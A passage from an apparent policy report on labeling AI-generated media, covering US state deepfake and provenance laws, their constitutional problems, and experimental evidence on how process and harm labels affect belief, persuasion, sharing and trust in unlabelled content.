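X has separately sued Minnesota. The state's attorney general asked a federal judge to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that the company still hadn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Neither challenge appears to have produced a final decision on whether the law violates the First Amendment. Minnesota's statute has therefore lasted longer than California's mainly because of who sued and when, so its survival is weak evidence that it is constitutional.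 It is in some ways harsher than California's, since it carries criminal penalties and doesn't let people comply by adding a label.

### Federal protection of platforms

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content during the four months before an election, and it let candidates and officials sue platforms that didn't comply. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Judge Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 in August 2025 and declined to decide the free-speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

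This is a serious obstacle for compulsory labels based on deception. People who post deceptive content are unlikely to label it, so platforms are the obvious choice to do it. The AB 2655 ruling suggests that states can't simply require them to. Congress could amend Section 230, but that wouldn't resolve the First Amendment objections that Judge Mendez left undecided.

Section 230 is less of an obstacle to requiring AI providers to mark content, because it protects companies from liability for information that somebody else supplied, and the mark describes what the provider's own system did. The platform duties that begin in 2027 are harder to classify. They apply to users' posts, as AB 2655 did, but a platform only has to pass on data already in the file, not judge whether a post is deceptive or remove anything. This difference seems meaningful, but a platform could still argue that the state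 is controlling how it presents other people's content.

### Is a method-based duty legally safer?

Courts would probably allow a state to require labels based on how content was generated, at least when the requirement falls on AI companies and concerns hidden marks. California's act applies to a picture regardless of its topic or viewpoint, and a state official can enforce it without deciding what is true. The act therefore avoids most of the problems that caused AB 2839 to fail.

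California's law still requires speech, because a provider has to attach a message chosen by the state to every covered file. A provider could argue that this alone calls for strict scrutiny, and *Kohls v. Bonta* cites an earlier decision applying that standard to content-based compelled speech. California could answer that data nobody normally sees is more like a serial number than a statement, but this answer is less convincing once platforms have to display the data.

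California's better argument is that courts apply an easier test to some commercial disclosures. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. A statement such as "Our system made this file on 3 March" is clearly factual. Whether it is uncontroversial may depend on how platforms display it, and challengers could quote a public official who calls the resulting label "fake" to argue that it is controversial.

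The choice of test could decide the case, since strict scrutiny requires the state to show a compelling interest and the easier test doesn't. Under strict scrutiny, a method-based rule would do badly if the state defended it as a way to prevent deception, because it covers so much harmless content. The rule would fit almost perfectly if the state said its purpose was to tell people where content came from, but a judge might doubt that knowing the origin of a dragon drawing is a compelling interest.

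Breadth thus helps a labeling rule avoid strict scrutiny but hurts it if a court applies that test. A deception-based rule has the opposite problem, because it can leave harmless content alone only by distinguishing between kinds of content, which triggers strict scrutiny.

Two other Californian disputes suggest how judges treat compulsory disclosure by companies. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block a law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and that xAI has appealed. In a climate case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The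 result is encouraging for a mark that records what a company's own system did, but neither case concerns expression, and an AI picture may be political expression, such as a cartoon.

The cartoonist might also object to losing anonymity. US law strongly protects anonymous political speech, and each marked file carries a time and a unique identifier. California limits the risk of identification more than China does. It doesn't require providers to verify users' identities, and SB 1000 forbids them to demand more personal information than is strictly necessary to comply. A provider that keeps ordinary account records might still be able to connect a file to a customer.

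No one seems eager to use these arguments to challenge the marking duty. The committee's analysis of SB 1000 lists no opponents, and TechNet, a technology industry group, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Companies may think hidden marks cost little, or they may already be marking content for the EU. Their acceptance makes the law more likely to last but doesn't settle whether it is constitutional.

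The argument for legal safety becomes much weaker if a state puts the duty on ordinary speakers. A law requiring everyone to write "AI-generated" on any AI picture they post would be just as neutral about topic and truth, but it would make private citizens, including satirists, add a message to their own political speech. *Zauderer* would offer little support for such a law outside commerce. So the legal advantage comes only partly from basing the label on how content was generated, and much of it comes from requiring a company to record a fact about its own product.

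### The five test cases in California

The table applies AB 2839 as the legislature wrote it, although the state can't now enforce it.

| Case | AI Transparency Act | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI video of an invented speech | Provider must add a hidden mark. Large platforms must show provenance data from 2027. | Prohibited near an election if likely to harm a candidate, unless it is labelled satire or falls under another exception |
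| 2. Old flood photo presented as today's | No AI mark. A camera sold after 2027 might have recorded the date. | Outside the law |
| 3. False scene composed by hand | No AI mark | Outside the law, unless it shows something related to an election |
| 4. Realistic AI illustration beside a true report | Same as case 1 | Outside the law, unless it falsely portrays a candidate or election matter in a harmful way |
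| 5. Reporter's article that AI rewrote and an editor checked | Outside the law, which doesn't cover text | Outside the law, which covers only audio and visual media |

Neither California's act nor EU law requires a supporter who makes the invented speech at home to label it. But the AI provider must mark the file, and from 2027 California will require large platforms to tell viewers what the mark records. If the mark survives the upload, Californians could therefore see a notice that EU law doesn't require, even though California has dropped its own rule on visible labels.

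Whether AB 2839, the election law, applied depended heavily on a picture's topic. It would not have covered the handmade composite falsely showing a burning parliament. It might have covered a fake picture of a burning polling station made by the same person with the same software, because that picture could falsely undermine confidence in the election result. The AI Transparency Act would not require a mark on either handmade picture, but it would require one on both if an AI system had added the flames.

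## Do labels reduce belief in misleading content and its power to persuade?

China already requires platforms to tell people what an AI mark records, and California will require large platforms to do so from 2027. These notices protect viewers only if they change what people believe or do. In experiments, labels make people believe misleading AI images somewhat less, and "manipulated" may work slightly better than "AI-generated". But labels do little to make written political arguments less persuasive, and many viewers who know that a video is a deepfake still rely on what it shows.

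### "AI-generated", "manipulated" and "false"

*Labeling AI-generated media online* provides the most direct comparison of process labels and harm labels. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments for the paper with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. They preregistered both, committing to hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data.

Each participant saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. One post was about Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest in New York, and another about Joe Biden converting to Buddhism. Participants first said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then did unrelated tasks, which took their attention off the label, before rating how much they believed the post's main claim.

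In the October experiment, 3,223 people saw a post either without a label or with one of four labels in a small banner under the image. "AI-generated" was a plain process label. "False" was a harm label, with small print about a review by independent fact-checkers. "Manipulated" and "artificial" indicated that somebody had altered the content but didn't mention AI. The December experiment, with 4,356 people, tested combinations. All the labels in both experiments reduced belief, and these are the main results:

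| Label | Experiment | Fall in belief (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | October | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| "False" | October | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| "Manipulated" | October | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| "Misleading" plus "altered" | December | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| "Misleading" plus "AI-generated" | December | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose answers on the five-point belief scale had an SD of 1.2 points. A fall of 0.14 SD would be about 0.17 points, as if one viewer in six had moved down a point and the rest had not changed their answers. A fall of 0.34 SD would be as if two in five had moved down a point. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, and an effect is statistically significant if that range excludes zero.

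These effects are modest, and the differences between labels are smaller still. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.13 SD more than "AI-generated" did, which was only just significant (0.02 to 0.24). "False", the bluntest harm label, lowered it by 0.09 SD more than "AI-generated" did, which was not significant (−0.02 to 0.20). This is weak evidence that harm wording reduces belief more than process wording.

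Some experiments find that labels reduce belief in falsehoods, but The Debrief reports one in which disclosing AI use made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

### Putting both messages on one label

The December experiment crossed three versions of a process message (none, "edited or digitally altered", or "generated using artificial intelligence") with two versions of a harm message (none, or a warning that the image "could mislead people"), making six groups, one of which saw no label. Researchers could therefore measure what each message does alone and whether adding one changes the effect of the other.

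On average, across posts with and without the harm warning, the AI message lowered belief by 0.18 SD. Wittenberg and colleagues also report an interaction of 0.10 SD, which is the amount by which the combined label fell short of the two separate effects added together. From these figures one can work out that the AI message alone lowered belief by about 0.23 SD and the harm warning alone by about 0.21. The combined effect is then

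$$-0.23 - 0.21 + 0.10 = -0.34.$$

If the two messages had reinforced each other, the combined label would have lowered belief by more than 0.44 SD, the sum of their separate effects. It lowered belief by less than that, but the shortfall was not significant (−0.04 to 0.25), so the two effects may add up. For ratings of the image's credibility, however, the shortfall was 0.19 SD and significant (0.05 to 0.33).

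The most likely explanation is that the two messages overlap. A viewer who learns that AI made a picture of an arrest already has good reason to doubt that the arrest happened, so a further warning that the picture could mislead people adds little. Participants' ratings in December support this, as they rated "AI-generated" 0.21 SD more helpful than "misleading" for judging whether the content was true. In October, however, participants had rated "AI-generated" less helpful for this than the other three labels.

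Participants were more consistent about what a process label is supposed to convey. In both experiments, they rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than the harm-only label for understanding how the content was made, by 0.38 SD over "false" and 0.65 SD over "misleading". A combined label therefore has an advantage on content already found to be misleading, because viewers get both a warning and an explanation of what is wrong with the picture.

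### What the words suggest

In the 2023 five-country survey of label wording by Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand, people linked the word "manipulated" with misleading content, according to MIT Sloan. This gave some reason to expect a "manipulated" label to do well. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, reports that people in the survey thought of content described that way as intentionally misleading.

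This is a drawback if the label is compulsory. A newspaper that puts "manipulated" on a realistic illustration beside a true report would seem to admit a deception it never intended. A regulator that wants the extra 0.13 SD would need to be fairly sure the accusation is true, and so would need a deception-based trigger as well as a harm label.

The label "AI-generated" contains no such accusation, but it still made viewers in the experiments believe the posts less. People can know that plenty of AI content is harmless and still doubt a surprising news picture because it was made with AI.

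A label's design also matters, but its effect may be limited. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Gamage and colleagues compared ten labels that differed in tone, colour, icons, position and detail. All ten led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. The design affected how much participants trusted the label, but no design changed how much they engaged with the posts.

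### Labels on political arguments

An image of an arrest is supposed to be evidence that the arrest happened. A written argument for a policy gives reasons, which may be just as good if AI wrote them.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on text with 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Most experiments in this field recruit volunteers from online panels, but this one drew a random sample from postal addresses, so its results generalize better to the whole population. Everyone read an article about universal basic income styled like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

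The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six moving down a point. It also made people less interested in learning more about basic income, but did not significantly change their support for the policy. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so the article may not have persuaded anyone in the first place, and the result doesn't show that labels fail to weaken persuasion.

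In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring opinions before and after people read a message. Each of the 1,601 American participants read about one of four fairly obscure proposals, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

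The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label barely changed this, adding an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief in the label doesn't explain the result.

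Three features of the study probably made it harder for a label to have an effect. The label called the AI an expert, which no law requires and works partly as a recommendation. The messages were factually correct, so the study can't show whether a label would protect readers from an argument that used invented statistics. And in the group without a label, 31% of readers thought AI had written the text, so a label would have given them no new information.

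Other studies have found that labels do weaken persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made AI-written corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. In a study of 554 people, Ballot and colleagues found that talking to an AI system reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. In both cases, the label or the knowledge of AI use weakened a message that was correcting a falsehood, an effect legislators don't want labels to have.

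On balance, process labels seem unlikely to make AI-written political messages much less persuasive. A careful campaign would use accurate, well-argued messages, the kind on which labels seem to have the least effect.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A fabricated confession should be different, since it is worthless as evidence once viewers know that AI made it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people then disregard it. In two experiments, participants watched a deepfake of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. In a third, the deepfake showed an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read an explanation of what a deepfake is and a warning that the video was one.

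In the second experiment, people rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one, and −0.29 in a control group that watched a version in which background noise hid the confession. The warning therefore removed nearly two thirds of the video's effect, but the rest remained even though viewers had been told the confession never happened.

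Participants also explained their answers, so the researchers could count those who judged the person guilty because of what the fake video showed:

| Experiment | No warning | Specific warning | Got a warning and said the video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Official takes a bribe | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2. Official takes a bribe | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| 3. Vegan eats meat | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

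In the second experiment, the last column includes people who read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The groups were small, with as few as 30 people, so each percentage is uncertain. Still, people who said the video was fake relied on it nearly as often as the whole group that got a specific warning. Doubt about the label is therefore not the main reason people rely on the video, so a more convincing label might not help much.

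A less worrying explanation is that participants may have guessed the confession was there for a reason, as someone might reasonably do when judging whether a character in a story is guilty. Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew only what the experimenters showed them about him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with a fuller story, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, with statements from several people, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning was stronger than most real labels. It appeared on its own for at least five seconds before the video, and it combined a process message,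 that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, with a harm message, that its content was "likely to be false".

Viewers who were warned still thought the politician was guiltier than people who had only read the briefing did. In the second experiment, some versions of the video also began with a voiceover mentioning the witness's fraud convictions. The warning and this voiceover together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned group that heard the witness introduced as a respected doctor.

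Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves the event unexplained. If the politician wasn't driving, viewers don't know who was, and people who dislike an incomplete explanation go back to the only one they have. If this is right, a correction that gives the true story would work better than any label, whether "AI-generated" or "false". A fact-checker can sometimes provide that story, but an automatic notice based on a file's metadata can't.

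The case was again fictional, with only one named suspect. Viewers of a fake speech by a real politician could compare it with what they know of her, and Spearing and colleagues think warnings might work better in that situation. These experiments may therefore overstate how much a deepfake of a well-known person would influence warned viewers. They better match the case of a fake about a local official whom few voters know anything about.

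### Why people share what they doubt

A label that lowers belief may not reduce sharing. In the October experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief but had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share the post (−0.04 SD, interval −0.15 to 0.08). The December result was similar (−0.07, interval −0.18 to 0.04). The three October labels that didn't mention AI did reduce intentions to share. In December, the effects on sharing were smaller and varied less between labels, so it is again uncertain whether harm wording works better.

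The same label can lower belief in a picture, leave an argument as persuasive as before, and either increase or reduce sharing. People share posts because they are funny, matter to their friends or make an opponent look silly, and they can share a picture of Biden as a Buddhist for all these reasons while knowing it is fake. They may also believe a post but not share it because it looks like no effort went into it. Readers can accept an argument on its merits even if they rate its source as less reliable.

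Evidence from real platforms suggests that AI labels affect engagement more than the surveys indicate, at least for ordinary content. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure of AI content mandatory. Across about a million posts and eight experiments, people engaged less with posts they knew were made with AI, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Other changes on TikTok at the time could have affected the before-and-after comparison, but the experiments also found lower engagement. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports similar results from experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer. Engagement fell when they labelled identical content as AI-generated, and fell less for "AI-enhanced" content.

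The conflict with Wittenberg and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Their intervals allow for a modest fall in sharing, which a few thousand survey answers might miss but a million posts could reveal. They also tested only misleading images about news and celebrities. Much of what people post on TikTok is entertainment, where viewers may care more about a creator's skill and effort. If labels mainly reduce engagement with entertainment, they penalize honest creators, who then have a reason to stop declaring their AI use.

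The best field evidence on harm labels comes from Community Notes on X, where users write notes explaining why a post is misleading. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* analyzed more than 431 million reposts and found that notes reduced the later spread of misleading posts by 61.2% on average and made users 94.3% more likely to delete those posts. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that notes reduce both the spread of false posts and engagement with them.

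These effects look far larger than any in the surveys, but a note does more than a harm label, because it gives reasons and can embarrass the person who posted. Notes also often appear after the early burst of sharing. If a post would have collected 80% of its reposts before a note appeared, cutting the remaining 20% by 61.2% would prevent only about 12% of all reposts. A process label based on a mark in the file could appear from the first view, so it might prevent as much sharing as the note if it reduced sharing by 12% throughout. The surveys don't show for certain that a process label would have an effect of that size on misleading posts.

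### From one post to a whole feed

Surveys probably overstate what a label does on a platform. Participants are paid to look at a single post, yet some told Wittenberg and colleagues that they had missed the banner at first. People scrolling past hundreds of posts are more likely to miss it, and they may also get used to labels they see every day. A study with one unfamiliar label can't measure whether people get used to labels, or how labels affect the unlabelled posts around them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, did find an effect on unlabelled posts, about a fifth as large as the direct effect.

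Most of these experiments are also two or three years old, and people know much more about AI now. When Wang and colleagues told readers beforehand that news organisations increasingly use AI to write articles, the label had less effect on perceived accuracy, perhaps because those readers already had doubts about the unlabelled version. This hints that as AI content becomes normal, "AI-generated" labels may lose some of their power to make people doubt a false picture.

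A label has no direct effect on posts that don't carry it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found a platform's AI label on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts about topics such as war, disasters and politicians. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. If an "AI-generated" label lowers belief by 0.14 SD wherever it appears, labelling a third of deepfakes lowers average belief across all of them by less than 0.05 SD. Labelling every deepfake would triple that reduction, while changing the wording to "manipulated" on the same third would only about double it.

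## What do labels do to trust in true content and in content without a label?

A label that made people doubt everything would reduce belief in fake pictures, but a label protects people from deception only if they still believe what is true. Many experiments can't show whether they do. Wittenberg and colleagues, for example, tested labels only on misleading posts. Studies that include true posts are less encouraging. "AI-generated" labels usually make people doubt both true and false content, and seeing labels on some posts can make people slightly more likely to believe posts without labels.

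### Better judgement or more suspicion

What matters is the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. Suppose that people who see no labels believe 70% of true posts and 40% of false ones. The table shows three invented labels and their effects on the same posts:

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Gap | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 |
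| A label that improves judgement | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 1.20 |
| A label that spreads suspicion | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.78 |
| A label that confuses people | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.38 |

A study that used only false posts would correctly find that the suspicion label cut belief by 10 points. But the people who saw the label became more skeptical of true and false posts alike, and no better at telling them apart.

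The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. Write *T* for the share of true posts that somebody calls true and *F* for the share of false posts that they call true. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity and response bias are then

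$$d' = z(T) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(T) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The suspicion label leaves *d′* at 0.78 but moves *c* from −0.14 to +0.14, from a slight readiness to believe to a slight reluctance.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, review two earlier experiments in which deepfake warnings made viewers more sceptical of videos, whether or not the videos were deepfakes.

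### Headlines lose credibility whether true or false

Altay and Gilardi ran an early test of AI labels on both true and false news, with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain in 2023 and 2024. In their first experiment, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts. Each headline had a human-written version and one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Some groups saw accurate AI labels, some saw incomplete or partly wrong ones, and one group saw the word "false" on the false headlines.

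When every AI headline carried an "AI-generated" label, perceived accuracy fell by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, by about the same amount for true and false headlines. A "false" label lowered it by 0.58 points. In the group without labels, true headlines scored 1.32 points higher than false ones, so the AI label's effect was about a sixth of that gap. Averaging accuracy ratings with willingness to share gives drops of 2.66 percentage points for "AI-generated" and 9.33 for "false".

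The AI label lowered accuracy ratings about as much for human headlines that wrongly carried it as for AI headlines that rightly carried it. Readers who saw no labels rated the AI versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, and the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people, looked for the reason. Some participants saw only a label. Others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated": AI had polished a journalist's text, written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points on its own and by 0.08 with the full-automation definition. It had no significant effect with either of the other two definitions. People who get no explanation seem to assume that AI did the whole job.

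A more informative label might therefore do less damage to good journalism. Altay and Gilardi also describe work by Toff and Simon, in which articles with an AI label lost much less trust when readers could see a list of the sources the AI had used. But the label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so a definition that removes the drop for true headlines presumably removes it for false ones too.

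Readers who assume that labeled text was fully automated will also be right more often under some laws than others. The EU exempts AI text that someone has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, so a European reader who sees a compulsory label and assumes that no journalist checked the article will often be right. China has no such exemption, so readers there who assume the same about a carefully edited article will be wrong, and the newspaper will lose credibility it earned.

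### Pictures, true captions and false ones

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels on pictures, as Altay and Gilardi had on headlines. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, half from the US and half from the EU, and asked whether the claim in each post was true. There were six posts for each combination of true or false claim and AI or human-made image. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For a third group, the label was missing from some AI images and wrongly added to some photographs.

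The main results compare the control group with the other two groups together:

| Claim and image | One of the posts | Effect of labels in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | A hurricane has flooded Disneyland | People rejected the claim more often |
| True claim, AI image | Aircraft still land at Beirut airport despite air strikes | People believed the claim less often |
| False claim, human-made image | A photo of a 2014 fire, shown as a celebrity's burning mansion | People believed the claim more often |
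| True claim, human-made image | Heavy rain left cars piled up in Valencia's streets | No significant change |

Labels slightly improved participants' judgment of false claims beside AI images, from 82.1% correct without a label to 84.9% with one. Participants were already good at spotting these claims, which left little room for improvement.

Across all the posts, labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false. Sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). Someone with no response bias would be right 58% of the time with labels and 59% without. That difference is small, but legislators were hoping for an improvement.

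Response bias helps to explain the result. Participants in the groups shown labels became more reluctant to believe posts with AI images and less reluctant to believe posts with human-made ones. People seem to have used the label as a shortcut, taking "AI" to mean "false" and no label to mean "true". Höltervennhoff and colleagues had hoped that labels might prompt people to think harder about every claim, or at least about the labelled ones.

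This matters for two of the five test cases. If a newspaper puts a realistic AI illustration beside a true report and labels it as EU law requires, readers may doubt the report. The old flood photo, which no AI label covers, may become a little more convincing because other posts have labels. However, the researchers found too few true posts with AI images, so they took AI images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. A picture an editor chose to fit a story might raise less suspicion.

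Participants also relied on labelling when it was wrong. They found AI pictures more believable without a label, and genuine photographs less believable with one. In a focus group, some participants worried that wrong labels on historical photographs might lead people to question the Holocaust or the September 11 attacks.

People can also mislabel content on purpose. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hameleers and Marquart showing that malicious labels can make authentic content less credible. A politician caught on video could use this by calling the recording a deepfake. A rule that makes AI labels common gives people a familiar way to make such an accusation, though it may also give honest people a record to refute it.

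### Science posts and policy news

The most awkward result for supporters of labels comes from Lin and Zhang, whose study appeared in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026. They showed 433 people correct and incorrect science texts, with and without a disclosure of AI use. Disclosure made correct texts less credible and incorrect ones more credible. (The Debrief's account of labels that made misinformation seem more credible probably describes this same experiment, so it shouldn't count twice.)

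The cause of this result is unclear. A dislike of AI would lower both ratings, and a belief that machines are objective would raise both. The label may have distracted readers from the text. If people judge a text partly by its source, and every labelled text has the same source, their ratings of correct and incorrect texts should move closer together, lowering the first and raising the second. This is a guess, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. Li and Yang also tested labels on accurate and inaccurate texts and, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found no significant effect on accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

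In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article about basic income. The experiment included no false article, so it can't show whether the label changed the gap in perceived accuracy between true and false articles. But it used a random sample of British adults, so it is good evidence that the loss of trust isn't limited to people who volunteer for online panels.

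It also tested whether an AI label on one article makes people distrust everything online. Participants who saw the label were no more concerned about misinformation in online news than those who didn't (a difference of −0.014 points on a five-point scale). Altay and Gilardi likewise found no effect on trust in news or journalists. The distrust seems limited to the labelled item, at least after a single sitting.

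### The implied-truth effect

In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that attaching fact-checking warnings to some false headlines raised people's accuracy ratings of headlines without warnings, which they called the implied-truth effect. Readers who think someone is checking headlines may reasonably assume that a headline without a warning has passed. Pawelczyk and colleagues convert the figures to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, a warning lowered belief in its headline by about 0.032, while belief in headlines without one rose by about 0.011. Larger warnings in a second experiment increased both effects, but the gain was still about a third of the loss.

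Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for implied authenticity, the equivalent effect for AI labels, among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six were genuine news photographs, and six were pictures that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label. Participants said whether the event in each picture had really happened.

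On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label by 0.093. The effects were nearly equal, but they don't cleanly compare wording about process with wording about harm, because people who saw "Misleading" also saw small print disclosing that the post contained AI media. Belief in pictures without a label rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100).

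Some of that gain was justified. Half of the 12 pictures were genuine, but once three fakes had labels, six of the remaining nine were genuine. Knowing this should have raised a person's confidence in an unlabelled picture from 50% to 67%, but participants' confidence rose by only about two points. The gain was larger for genuine photographs (0.024) than for fakes without a label (0.011, not significant), although the study was too small to establish a real difference. In this feed, implied authenticity may mostly have helped people believe genuine photographs.

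In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the same inference was a mistake. Half of their human-made images had false captions, so a missing AI label was no guide to whether a claim was true. People still believed the false captions more. Real feeds probably fall somewhere in between. The more cheapfakes a feed contains, the less safe it is to trust a picture because it has no AI label.

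A rough calculation shows how much coverage labels need. Let *f* be the fall in belief when a false picture gets a label, *r* the rise when it doesn't, and *k* the share of false pictures with labels. Average belief in false pictures then changes by

$$r(1-k) - fk,$$

which is negative only if *k* is greater than *r*/(*f* + *r*). With the German figures for "AI-generated", this is 0.019/0.110, or about 17%. Given the uncertainty in *r* alone, the break-even point could be anywhere from 6% to 25%.

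That is uncomfortably close to what platforms achieve. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of deepfakes, and Science Feedback found them on 16.5% of misleading posts with AI images or video. Including misleading posts made without AI, which never get an AI label, makes the share far lower. However, the calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because a quarter of the posts in the German feeds had labels, and people who see a label on only one post in a hundred have less reason to draw conclusions from posts without one.

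People may also distrust the labelling system too much to rely on it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues labelled every AI image correctly for one group, yet 67.3% of participants in that group said they had noticed AI images without labels. The question was leading, but people who think the system misses AI images are less likely to assume that an unlabelled image is authentic.

In *It Works When It Works*, labels changed beliefs about how images were made but not about how truthful they were. If the same holds for images without labels, people might wrongly infer from a missing label that an AI image is a photograph and still not believe what it appears to show. Misjudging an image's origin and misjudging its truth are separate mistakes, so a study that asks about only one will miss the other.

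### Labels for genuine content

One remedy is to label genuine content too. When Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" labels to true headlines, the implied-truth effect on the remaining headlines disappeared, presumably because readers no longer took a missing label as a sign that a headline had passed a check. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "human-made" labels in the same way. YouTube already shows a "captured with a camera" notice on some videos whose metadata confirms it, and from 2028 California will require new cameras to offer provenance data.

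But a fact-checker who marks a headline "verified" has looked at the claim, whereas the signature behind a "captured with a camera" label shows only where the picture came from. The old flood photo could carry a valid signature. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of provenance information with the credibility of the media it described. A viewer who made that mistake might trust the flood photo more because of its signature, unless the platform displayed the capture date prominently.

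### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict between the studies is only apparent. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on headlines without labels, while the German study found one on pictures. But the second headline experiment estimated a rise of 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The German effect would be about 0.095 points on that scale, which is inside the interval, so the headline study didn't rule out an effect of that size.

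The comparison group also matters. Altay and Gilardi describe work by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 when participants saw both AI and human labels. The contrast seems to have made people pay more attention to who wrote each headline. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told their control group that some posts contained AI images. This may have already put those participants on guard, which would make the labels look less effective than they are.

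Labels probably affect trust in text and pictures differently too. A photograph can be evidence that something happened, and it loses that value when readers learn that AI made it, but a headline's claim is just as easy to check after they learn that AI wrote it. This may explain why the German picture labels had a larger effect (about 9 points out of 100) than the headline labels (about 4 on the same scale), though the countries and years also differ. It doesn't explain Lin and Zhang's result, in which even the direction of the effect changed for incorrect texts.

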